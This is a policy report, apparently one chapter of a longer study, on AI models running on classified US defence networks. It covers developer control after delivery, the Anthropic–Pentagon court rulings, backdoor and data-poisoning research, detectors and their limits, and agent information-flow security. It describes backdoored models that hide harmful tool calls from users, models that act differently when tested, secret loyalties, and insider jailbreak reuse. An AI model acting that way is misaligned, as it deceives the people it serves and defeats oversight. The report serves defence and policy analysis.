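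Lee and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a fresh model to imitate one that has undergone unlearning makes the information much harder to recover. The method needs a large share of the computing power of a full retraining, and they tested it on small models. The dependable remedy is to return to a copy of the weights saved before the secret entered the training data and repeat the tuning without the secret. A site can do this only if it has kept a clean copy and a record of which documents went into every later version. Every model the agency has since distilled from the contaminated one needs the same treatment.

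## Can the developer still see, change or switch off the model after delivery?

An agency that wants a better version of its model usually has to ask the developer, because only the developer can train one. The developer's other powers after delivery depend on how the site runs the model, and public documents describe two arrangements. In the first, according to Anthropic's court filings, a fixed copy of Claude runs on another company's platform, where Anthropic cannot monitor or access it. In the second, which OpenAI announced in February 2026, OpenAI would keep running and updating the safety stack around its models in a cloud for classified work, with its own cleared staff involved. Anthropic and the Pentagon spent much of 2026 in court arguing about how much power a developer keeps under the first arrangement.

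### A fixed copy that its maker cannot reach

The best evidence on Anthropic's design comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The order sets out facts that the Pentagon did not dispute. They rest largely on statements that Anthropic filed, and no outsider has inspected the systems, but the government had strong reason to contradict them and offered no evidence against them.

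Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. After Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it cannot see what users type, alter the model or shut it down. It also cannot patch a fault in the weights, so it has to train a new model to replace the old one. The cloud providers and the Pentagon test the replacement before approving it for use. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

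The contract forbade two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything. Similar safeguards on the commercial version of Claude can sometimes intervene during a conversation. If an office on a classified network had broken the rules, Anthropic would have had to learn of it from its partner, an official or the press.

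Anthropic still influences the model after delivery because the effects of its training remain in the weights. Claude declines some requests because Anthropic trained it to, and it can do so without any connection to the company. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the general commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to provide one that suited the agency's work. The episode shows how a refusal can arise, but it is weak evidence of how often military users would meet one, because Claude Gov has fewer restrictions.

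The design means that an intruder who takes over Anthropic's own computers cannot reach the copies already running on classified networks and can affect only the next delivery. But because the delivered model never changes, a malicious insider who finds a prompt that gets past its training can probably use it again next month, and on every other copy of that version. The people best able to recognise the trick work at Anthropic and will never see it. The partner's administrators can rewrite the standing instructions that the model receives with each question and can change its tools, so they have more day-to-day power over its behaviour than Anthropic does.

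### A safety stack that the developer keeps running

OpenAI promised much more involvement when it announced its own agreement. It said it would keep "full discretion" over its safety stack and would run and update its own classifiers, which are smaller programs that estimate whether a prompt or answer belongs to a forbidden category. OpenAI said this would let it verify independently that the Pentagon respected three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. It also ruled out running its models on edge devices (computers in the field, such as those on a drone), because a model there could power autonomous weapons.

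This account is weaker evidence than the facts in Lin's order. OpenAI published it the day after reaching the agreement, to explain why it had signed when Anthropic had not, and quoted only some of the contract. OpenAI did not say whether a classifier can block a request or only flag it. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo, which Lin quotes from a press report. He was not neutral either, because he had just lost the business to OpenAI. The order does support OpenAI on one point. OpenAI had complained that other laboratories relied mainly on usage policies in national security work, and Anthropic's two limits did depend on a contract, although Claude's training was a further safeguard.

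What OpenAI calls a "cloud-only" deployment can still be cut off from the internet, because a cloud for Secret data is itself isolated. New classifiers therefore have to pass the same import checks as any other software, and the staff who run them need clearances. Suppose the analyst's agent asks the model to compare the phone records of several hundred people, and a classifier flags the request as possible domestic surveillance. Somebody has to read the records, or at least the prompt, to find out whether the people are Americans. If the investigation is restricted to a short list of officials, OpenAI's engineer has no need to know, so either the engineer is added to the list or the check does not happen.

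The contract allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", and OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the government broke the terms. That right does not by itself give OpenAI the technical means to switch the models off. The June 2026 memorandum's rule against shutdowns by companies may since have led the Pentagon to insist on being able to run the models without OpenAI's cooperation, but the published terms don't settle this. The agreement did not cover intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency, which would need a new one.

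Regular updates also create a route into the enclave for malicious or faulty code. In 2020, investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates to network software from the company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers had installed a tainted version, which looked trustworthy because it carried the company's valid signature. An attacker who could tamper with a classifier could train it to ignore one subject, so that an accomplice's misuse raised no alarm. Mistakes can also do damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A badly tuned classifier that could block requests might cut off an intelligence unit during an operation. Neither incident involved AI or is known to have started on a classified network, but both spread through an update channel that customers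 trusted.

OpenAI's cleared employees would be attractive recruits for a foreign intelligence service because they would understand both the model and the customer's systems.

| | Fixed copy on a partner's platform (Anthropic) | Safety stack run by the developer (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can fix a fault? | The partner can change instructions and tools; only Anthropic can train a replacement | OpenAI can also update its classifiers; a fault in the weights still requires a new model |
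| Who can detect misuse? | The government and the partner | The government and OpenAI, if its staff may see the relevant text |
| Who can alter behaviour after delivery? | The government and the partner | The government, and OpenAI through the safety stack |
| Who can withdraw service? | The government can stop using it; Anthropic can withhold new versions, but the installed copy keeps working | The government can stop using it; OpenAI claims a right to terminate, but has not said whether it could stop the system |
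| What new route of attack appears? | Known tricks keep working on an unchanged model, out of its maker's sight | A corrupted update, or a recruited employee |
| How good is the evidence? | Facts the Pentagon did not dispute in court | The company's own announcement |

### Four pages about a remote switch

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that every AI contract permit "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei kept them partly because Anthropic's testing had convinced the company that Claude could not yet handle lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel its services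 as essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label.

The Pentagon's technical case is a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who later ran the migration away from Claude. He wrote it on 2 March, after both announcements. Michael warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also feared "drift", meaning that the model could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. He wrote that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

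Anthropic answered the first two fears by pointing to the design described above. A company with no connection to a model cannot switch it off, and new data cannot cause drift in a model that no longer learns. A fixed model does become outdated, but its users can see that happening and its maker does not cause it. Lin found nothing in the government's record that explained how Anthropic could disable or alter a deployed model. By the summer, the Pentagon's lawyers had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

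The fear of hidden biases is harder to dismiss because Anthropic fully controls the model's training. Lin pointed out that the government had not explained why its own tests before deployment would miss such faults. Neither side answered in court the scientific question of whether those tests would find them.

Michael also claimed that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. A commander could reasonably find that alarming, but the call would have been a request for permission under a contract, and the answer would not have changed how Claude's software worked. Michael also claimed that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The executive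 had made a remark to a software vendor, and the record does not show whether it concerned the model's reliability, the law or something else. Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection.

Lin first ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, when she issued a preliminary injunction. She wrote that nothing in the law supported the "Orwellian notion" of branding an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In her final ruling on 27 August, she went further, holding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had denied it a fair hearing beforehand and had misused the statute. Anthropic lost on only one of its main claims, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

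Part of Lin's reasoning was that the government's behaviour was incompatible with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered compelling Anthropic to keep working for the Pentagon. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." Officials later discussed using Anthropic's new Mythos model in sensitive work. A government may want a supplier's product and still worry about the supplier's terms, but that is a more modest worry than the memo's, which was about a hostile company able to switch off its model.

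### The appeals court asks a different question

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Congress allows only the federal appeals court in Washington to hear challenges under the second. That court ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one. The two judgments conflict less than their results suggest, because the laws are worded differently. The law Lin considered covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. The law the appeals court considered covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt it or deny its use.

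The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) opens with the majority's reasons for finding "ample support" for Hegseth's decision. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude. Those restrictions had stopped Claude from carrying out tasks for government users more than once. A recent dispute over an overseas operation, seemingly the one that began with the executive's remark, had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. These reasons all concern what Anthropic does before delivery or says afterwards, so none of them requires the company to have access to a running model.

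Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority, read the statute's verbs by their dictionary meanings. To "manipulate" a product means to arrange or control it skilfully, and to "deny" means to decline to grant something, so neither requires a bad motive. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, Katsas wrote that the test is what Anthropic does, not why. He also rejected the claim of retaliation. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he observed that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon kept giving it work, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term.

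The majority relied partly on the facts that Anthropic trains limits into its models and that some government users have met refusals. The belief that Claude might fail the Pentagon in a future operation is a prediction, and the majority gave Hegseth's judgment on it extra deference because it concerned national security. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The ruling therefore shows that a court will let the Pentagon act on its doubts, not that Anthropic can spy on or disable Claude inside a classified network.

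Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her reading, Congress wrote the law against "nefarious actors" who use deception, and openly stated contract terms are not deceptive. She warned that, on the majority's view, any contractor able and willing to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable is certain to count as a manipulator. She would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone and did not reach the constitutional claims. (The case summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* has her arguing that Anthropic did fit the legal definition, which appears to be a slip for "did not".)

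The Pentagon has a good argument that holds even if the developer has no remote switch. If the model refuses a request at the wrong moment, the harm is the same whether or not the company intended it, and nobody can test every situation in advance. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a policy institute that backs the administration, faulted Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Because new versions arrive regularly, a customer who distrusts the supplier has to decide again with each delivery whether to trust it.

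But the argument applies to every developer, because all of them train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI said that it would not supply versions without safety training. Its design would also let the company alter the filters while the model is in use, which is closer to what Michael feared than anything Anthropic could do. The difference that mattered to the Pentagon was that OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" in its contract. That may be a sensible way to choose a supplier, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) agrees that the Pentagon may pick its own contractors. But the contract does not change what OpenAI is technically able to do, and a foreign intelligence service that broke into OpenAI would not be bound by the company's promises.

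On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not answered by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published that day, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

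### How late do fixes arrive?

Nobody has published figures on how long a safety fix takes to reach a classified network. The delay must depend on what needs fixing. If the analyst's agent has a dangerous tool, a site administrator can remove it the same day. A new classifier has to come from the developer, pass the import checks and be tested, and the site must confirm that it does not block legitimate work. If the fault lies in the weights, the developer has to train a new model and the government has to evaluate it from the beginning.

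The dates of known installations give a rough idea of how long new models take to reach classified networks. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Microsoft's isolated version for the intelligence agencies went live almost 14 months later, in May 2024, though it had not yet been accredited. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and it was running on the classified network at Los Alamos by late August, about four months later. Both were first installations, which take more work than replacing one version with the next. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 set a target of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release, but no public evidence shows how often classified networks meet it.

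Even a month's delay in installing a fix is long if the weakness is public. If the developer blocks a published trick on its commercial service within a day, but a site installs the fix after 30 days, the trick works there for another 29 days. During that time, a cleared insider could use it, or a foreign intelligence service could plant it in a document.

Refusing frequent updates has the advantage that analysts use the same version the site's testers examined. Under OpenAI's design, a new classifier can change which requests succeed without any change to the model, so earlier test results no longer describe the whole system. The agency must then either retest after each update, which delays the fix, or trust the developer's tests. As a compromise, it could install urgent classifier updates quickly and keep the previous version ready for an administrator to restore if the new one fails.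 Public information doesn't show whether any classified site does this.

### Six months to remove one supplier

The government's deadlines for removing Claude are the best public measure of how much it depended on one supplier. On 27 February, Trump and Hegseth both allowed six months for the removal. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, by 1 September. Michael estimated that about a tenth of the classified work was still running on Claude nine days after that deadline.

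So the Pentagon kept Claude on its most sensitive networks for more than half a year after calling it an unacceptable threat. Anthropic's lawyers pointed out that the government was contradicting itself by banning contractors from using Claude while requiring the company to keep supplying it. A more charitable explanation is that removing Claude at once would have done more damage than keeping it. It was the only frontier model on those networks when the dispute began, analysts had built their work around it, and in February no replacement had been approved.

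The delay had several possible causes, and the public record does not show how much each contributed. An office that switches models has to rewrite instructions it had tuned to Claude, check that its agents still use their tools correctly and obtain security approval, even if connecting the new model is quick, as a source close to Palantir claimed. The lawsuits may also have contributed to the delay. Lin's injunction in March suspended one designation, but the other remained in force because the appeals court refused in April to suspend it. The Pentagon reaffirmed that designation on 3 June, according to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026).

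Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the transition. Amodei had already offered several times to assist with a handover. Under the fixed design, the installed copies would have kept running without the company's help, so the Pentagon did not face a sudden loss of service. But it risked losing fixes, because an office about to remove a model has little reason to test and approve a new version. Any flaw that outsiders discovered in Claude that summer could have gone unfixed on classified networks until the migration reached those networks.

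OpenAI's design would make a break with the Pentagon more abrupt. If OpenAI withdrew its engineers and stopped updating the classifiers, the Pentagon would have to run the model with ageing classifiers, replace them with its own or stop using the model. The eight agreements of May 2026 give the Pentagon other companies to turn to, but an office can switch quickly only if a second model is already approved on the same network and someone has tested the office's agents with it.

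## Could a model arrive with a hidden fault, and would testing find it?

The Pentagon warned that Claude might contain hidden biases or backdoors, a problem that affects every supplier's models. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a model encounters a particular trigger, such as a phrase in a document. Researchers have planted backdoors in many models, and detection methods catch some and miss others. They ran these experiments outside classified networks, mostly on models much smaller than those the Pentagon uses. There is no public report of a backdoored model on a classified network, but an untriggered backdoor would be hard to notice.

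### Where a fault can enter, and what a signature catches

An attacker can tamper with a model's software or with its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats tampered software as a familiar problem, because malware scanners can look for malicious code, including code hidden in a model file. A fault in the weights involves no malicious code for a scanner to find.

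Much of a model's training data comes from the public web, where anyone can publish a document that a developer might collect. A malicious employee could add examples to the smaller datasets that developers use later in training, or change the weights before release. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) identifies several other places where a fault can enter after the original training, including adapters, compressed versions of the weights and the descriptions that tell an agent what its tools do. The analyst's agent relies on such a description to use its file search, so someone who rewrote the description could affect how the agent searches without changing the model.

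The hash and signature on a delivered model show only that nobody has altered the file since the developer signed it. If the training data contained poisoned documents, the signature on the resulting weights is still valid, as the signatures on the tainted SolarWinds updates were.

| Fault | Does the developer's signature on the weights reveal it? | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents in the training data | No | Screening the data before training |
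| An insider changes the training or the weights before signing | No | Two-person approval and a record of every training run |
| Someone alters the weights after signing | Yes | Restoring a clean copy |
| Someone alters an adapter | No, because the adapter is a separate file | A separate signature on the adapter |
| A fault appears when the site compresses the weights | No, because compression changes the hash in any case | Testing and signing the compressed version |
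| Someone alters the serving code or tool descriptions | No | Signing these files too, and reviewing each change |

In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich built models that behaved normally at full precision but maliciously after compression. A site therefore has to test the version it will run.

### How much poison does it take?

*Sleeper Agents*, published by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic in January 2024, made this problem widely known. They trained models to behave well in ordinary use and badly when a cue appeared. One model normally wrote secure code but inserted security flaws when given the cue. Microsoft recounts that several safety training methods then failed to remove the backdoors. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour could hide a backdoor instead. Hubinger and colleagues had full control of the training, so they showed that a backdoor could survive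 safety training, but not that an outsider could plant one.

An outsider might need only a few hundred documents to plant a hidden fault in a model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports on 72 models trained from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to make the models produce gibberish when a trigger appeared. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training data.

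Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. If the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant, large models are no harder to poison, and their developers also collect more text from places an attacker can reach. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and frontier models are far larger than the largest model tested, which had 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, more training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

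A backdoor can make an agent take harmful actions as well as write harmful text. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models to add a harmful tool call to the one the user needed whenever a cue appeared. The agents did so in at least 99.6 per cent of triggered requests, and at normal settings their replies never mentioned it. An analyst who read only the agent's summary would therefore not know about the harmful call. The original models, shown the same call, mentioned it more than 90 per cent of the time.

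In 161 training runs on one of the models, no attack with fewer than 750 poisoned examples created a backdoor, but attacks with about 1,000 or more often did. Adding clean examples did not prevent this. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, however, the agent often misbehaved without the cue, which made the fault easier to detect.

These numbers matter for the Pentagon's plan to train models on classified data. An adversary who expects the Pentagon to train on the documents it collects could plant poisoned ones among them. A cleared employee could also add poisoned examples directly to the training data. Either route would poison the model inside the enclave, after the developer had delivered it clean. No public evidence shows that anyone has tried this.

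### Why random tests miss a rare trigger

Suppose that a fraction p of possible test prompts contains the trigger, and that testers run N prompts chosen independently. The chance that at least one of them contains it is

1 − (1 − p)^N,

or roughly N × p when that product is small. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a billion, a million tests have only a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting it. The testers would need about three billion prompts for a 95 per cent chance. The attacker does not need luck, because someone who knows the trigger can put it in a document that the analyst's agent will read.

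Clean results also don't rule out a rare fault. If 10,000 tests find nothing, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the model misbehaves on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 prompts of the kind they tried. A model with the one-in-a-billion trigger misbehaves far less often than that.

Testers are more likely to find a trigger if it does not have to be exact, and Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions often work too. If such variants made a working trigger a thousand times more common, a million tests would have a 63 per cent chance of finding one. The testers must still recognise the result as a fault, which is easy if it is gibberish but harder if it is an intelligence summary that slightly understates a threat. Some models also behave differently when they appear to be under test.

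### Detectors, false alarms and misses

Because random testing is so weak, researchers look for traces that a backdoor leaves in the model. Microsoft's scanner prompts a model to reproduce memorised fragments of its training data, which often include the poisoned examples, and then tries those fragments as triggers. Matsuoka reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The clean sample is small, and a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5 per cent chance of clearing all 13.

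The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Microsoft says the scanner has more difficulty with varied harmful output, such as different pieces of insecure code, which would be more useful to a foreign intelligence service than a fixed phrase. The memorised examples may also be hard to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports an experiment where only one of 512 samples from a backdoored model related to the backdoor.

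The test closest to a government's position is Hughes, Xing and colleagues' *ToxScreen* (2026), a collection of about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data and no copy known to be clean. One method tried about 24,000 random word fragments and ranked them by how often they set off the misbehaviour. It ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 test settings, but the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves. A defender could try every fragment in a model's vocabulary, but not every phrase. Three more sophisticated search methods never found the trigger.

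The ranking also produced false alarms. On one model, 97 per cent of the random fragments set off the misbehaviour, so the method could not distinguish a planted backdoor from generally weak safeguards. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model with such weak safeguards deserves suspicion anyway, which is sensible advice for a buyer but does not identify an attack. On another model, the real trigger ranked 345th.

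Some detectors examine a model's weights directly. One described in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) flagged every backdoored model in the paper, but in one test it also flagged two of six clean models. Those two had learned at a slower rate than the models used to set the alarm threshold. A correction removed both false alarms. A government that does not know how a developer trained its model could get similar false alarms without recognising them.

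Other methods monitor the model while it runs. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of the Sleeper Agents models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it ranked triggered inputs above ordinary ones more than 99 per cent of the time, although its training examples did not include the trigger. Such a classifier would raise an alarm during an attack, not before the model was installed. It may also be less accurate if the backdoor's maker trained the model to evade it.

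A monitor can instead check each tool call before it runs, without access to the weights. In tests by Pallakonda and colleagues, such a monitor caught every harmful call but flagged 1.73 per cent of legitimate ones. If the agents in the analyst's office made 10,000 legitimate calls a day, the monitor would raise about 173 false alarms. All the harmful calls in the tests were the same, so the result does not show how well the monitor would catch other kinds. The monitor would miss a backdoor that altered the analyst's report without using a tool.

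A hidden loyalty to a person or organisation may be even harder to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that fixed sets of questions exposed none of their altered models unless the auditor knew whom the model favoured. In more open-ended tests, unaltered models sometimes looked loyal too.

### What government testing can establish

The Pentagon and its cloud providers have not published their tests of Claude Gov. More is known about the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, which signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements build on Biden-era partnerships, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release*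 (2026), which quotes CAISI's aim as "to better assess frontier AI capabilities". Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) lists the risks under review as cybersecurity, misuse and broader national security concerns.

One successful test run can prove that a model has a capability, such as breaking into a network, but no number of clean runs can prove that it has no backdoor. A backdoored model can also score normally. In the SilentCall experiments, the larger poisoned model did about as well as the original across 18 standard benchmarks, and alignment tests did not expose it.

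The version that CAISI tests before public release may also differ from the one on a classified network. Matsuoka argues that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify how it will behave inside an agent, because a trigger may depend on a particular tool or on several documents together. To learn how the analyst's agent behaves, the government would have to test it with its real tools, instructions and file types, and retest it when those change.

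The White House has its own framework for vetting frontier models before release, but it will share the details only with selected companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, August 2026). Secrecy makes it harder for an attacker to design a backdoor that passes the vetting, but it also prevents outside experts from checking whether the framework includes tests for backdoors.

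### Are open-weight models safer or riskier?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it, so outside researchers can look for faults before a government installs it. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike did not claim that DeepSeek had intended this, and suggested that it could be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's line. The case shows that a fault can depend on a rare subject even if nobody planted it.

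In an evaluation published in September 2025, CAISI found that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents using US frontier models. This is a serious weakness in an agent, but it is not evidence of a backdoor.

Open publication also helps attackers. They can alter a copy of the model and upload it under a similar name, or use the published weights to rehearse an attack on a site that runs the same model. To avoid altered copies, a site should get the file from the original publisher and check its hash. These steps won't detect a fault the publisher put in the model, and the site usually can't inspect all the training data because publishers of open weights rarely release all of it.

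With a closed model, fewer people can alter the weights, and the customer knows which company to hold responsible. But outside researchers cannot scan it, because tools such as Microsoft's need the model files. On a classified network the files are on the government's premises, so a scan is technically possible. Confidential computing, which hides the weights from the site, would hinder the scan. The developer and the government could agree to run the scanner inside the protected region, but no public document shows that any supplier has done so.

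Matsuoka argues that a model's national origin is not evidence of a backdoor, because a data poisoner, a downstream developer or a careless distributor can compromise a model from any country. China's 2017 intelligence law, however, requires organisations to support state intelligence work, which gives the Pentagon a reason to consider sabotage more likely in a Chinese model. Origin can therefore affect how likely an attack is, but only an examination can show whether a particular file is faulty. An American model is not safe by default either, since its developer also collects text from the public web.

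None of the eight companies in the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements is Chinese, but an American supplier can build a product on a Chinese open-weight model, so the Pentagon would have to ask where the weights came from. Isolating the network would not stop a faulty model of any origin from writing insecure code or misleading an analyst.

### Can the developer provide the missing assurance?

The developer can look for poison in the training data, which the customer normally never sees. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, an AI monitor that read samples of the data picked out poisoned examples even when they were a small share of the data, though less precisely as that share fell. The developer can also record who changed each dataset and which data went into each version of a model. The government needs a reason to believe those records, and an outside auditor could provide one.

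On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". On 3 December the companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

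- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That would cover an agent that breaks into another system, but the published commitments do not mention backdoors or the security of training data. Emil Michael, who warned of possible backdoors in Claude, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the dates, so the Pentagon could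 ask for commitments on both.

Of the eight companies with Pentagon agreements for classified networks, only SpaceX, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI made the commitments in the accord.

An auditor would need the training data, the weights and the records of who changed them to say anything useful about backdoors. The companies have not announced what access they will give. An audit of a commercial model would not necessarily cover a separate version built for national security customers, such as Claude Gov. If the Pentagon later trained that version on classified data, the auditor would need security clearances to examine it.

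## How could an agent leak secrets or be hijacked by what it reads?

Even a model without hidden faults can do harm as an agent, because it works from whatever text it has just read. It can repeat a secret to a colleague who has no need to know it, or obey an instruction that an adversary hid in a document. Security researchers have theorized about both dangers since the 1970s, but their theories assume that a computer can keep one person's data apart from another's, and a language model mixes everything it reads. No government has published a case of such a leak or hijacking on a classified network, and all the experimental evidence comes from outside those networks.

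### Rules from the age of shared mainframes

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed their model of computer security for the US Air Force in 1973. *Parallax* (2026), a security design for AI agents, sums up the model's two rules as "no read up, no write down". A program working at the Secret level may not open a Top Secret file, and a program working at Top Secret may not write to a Secret one. The second rule is meant to restrain software, not people with Top Secret clearances, who write unclassified emails every day. A program that has read a Top Secret file might copy part of it to a lower level because of a bug or tampering, and the rule prevents this even if nobody has inspected the program.

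Kenneth Biba reversed the rules a few years later to protect data from corruption. His levels rank data by how far a system can trust it, regardless of secrecy. *SPA* (2026), a design for AI agents that keep data between requests, applies his principle that untrustworthy data should not influence actions that require trustworthy inputs. For example, a web page should not determine which files an agent deletes.

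Classification levels form a ladder, but governments also divide secrets into compartments, which are groups of secrets on one subject that require separate permission. In 1976 Dorothy Denning described the resulting structure as a lattice. Each label has a level and a set of compartments. Information may flow from label a to label b, written a ⊑ b, only if b's level is at least as high and b includes all of a's compartments. When a program combines two inputs, the result gets the lowest label that covers both, called their join and written a ⊔ b. With two invented compartments, Harbour and Lantern:

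(Secret, {Harbour}) ⊔ (Secret, {Lantern}) = (Secret, {Harbour, Lantern}).

A reader of the combined document needs access to both compartments, even though the level is still Secret.

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined this goal precisely in 1982 and called it noninterference. If a system runs twice with the same public inputs but different secrets, someone without clearance should see no difference between the two runs. Any difference they can see means information has leaked. This definition also covers indirect leaks. For example, a system that replies "access denied" for a secret file but "not found" for a missing one reveals that the secret file exists, even without showing its contents.

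Designers of AI systems still start from these ideas. *enclawed* (2026), a security layer for AI assistants, compares several access-control models and adopts Bell and LaPadula's with compartments added, partly because it fits government classification naturally.

### Why an agent soon marks everything secret

A model's context window is the text it works from at a given moment: its standing instructions, the user's question, documents and tool results. The model can draw on all of this for every word it writes, and nobody can reliably tell which document influenced which sentence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, therefore says that for now a system can only assume the output carries the labels of all the inputs.

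This rule is safe but soon makes an agent useless. Suppose the analyst's agent reads nine reports from no particular compartment and one from Lantern, and then drafts a message about the time of a meeting. The message now carries the Lantern label. If the agent saves it as a note, every later task that uses the note gets the label too. Researchers call this label creep: labels can only rise, so after a few weeks the agent can hardly share anything.

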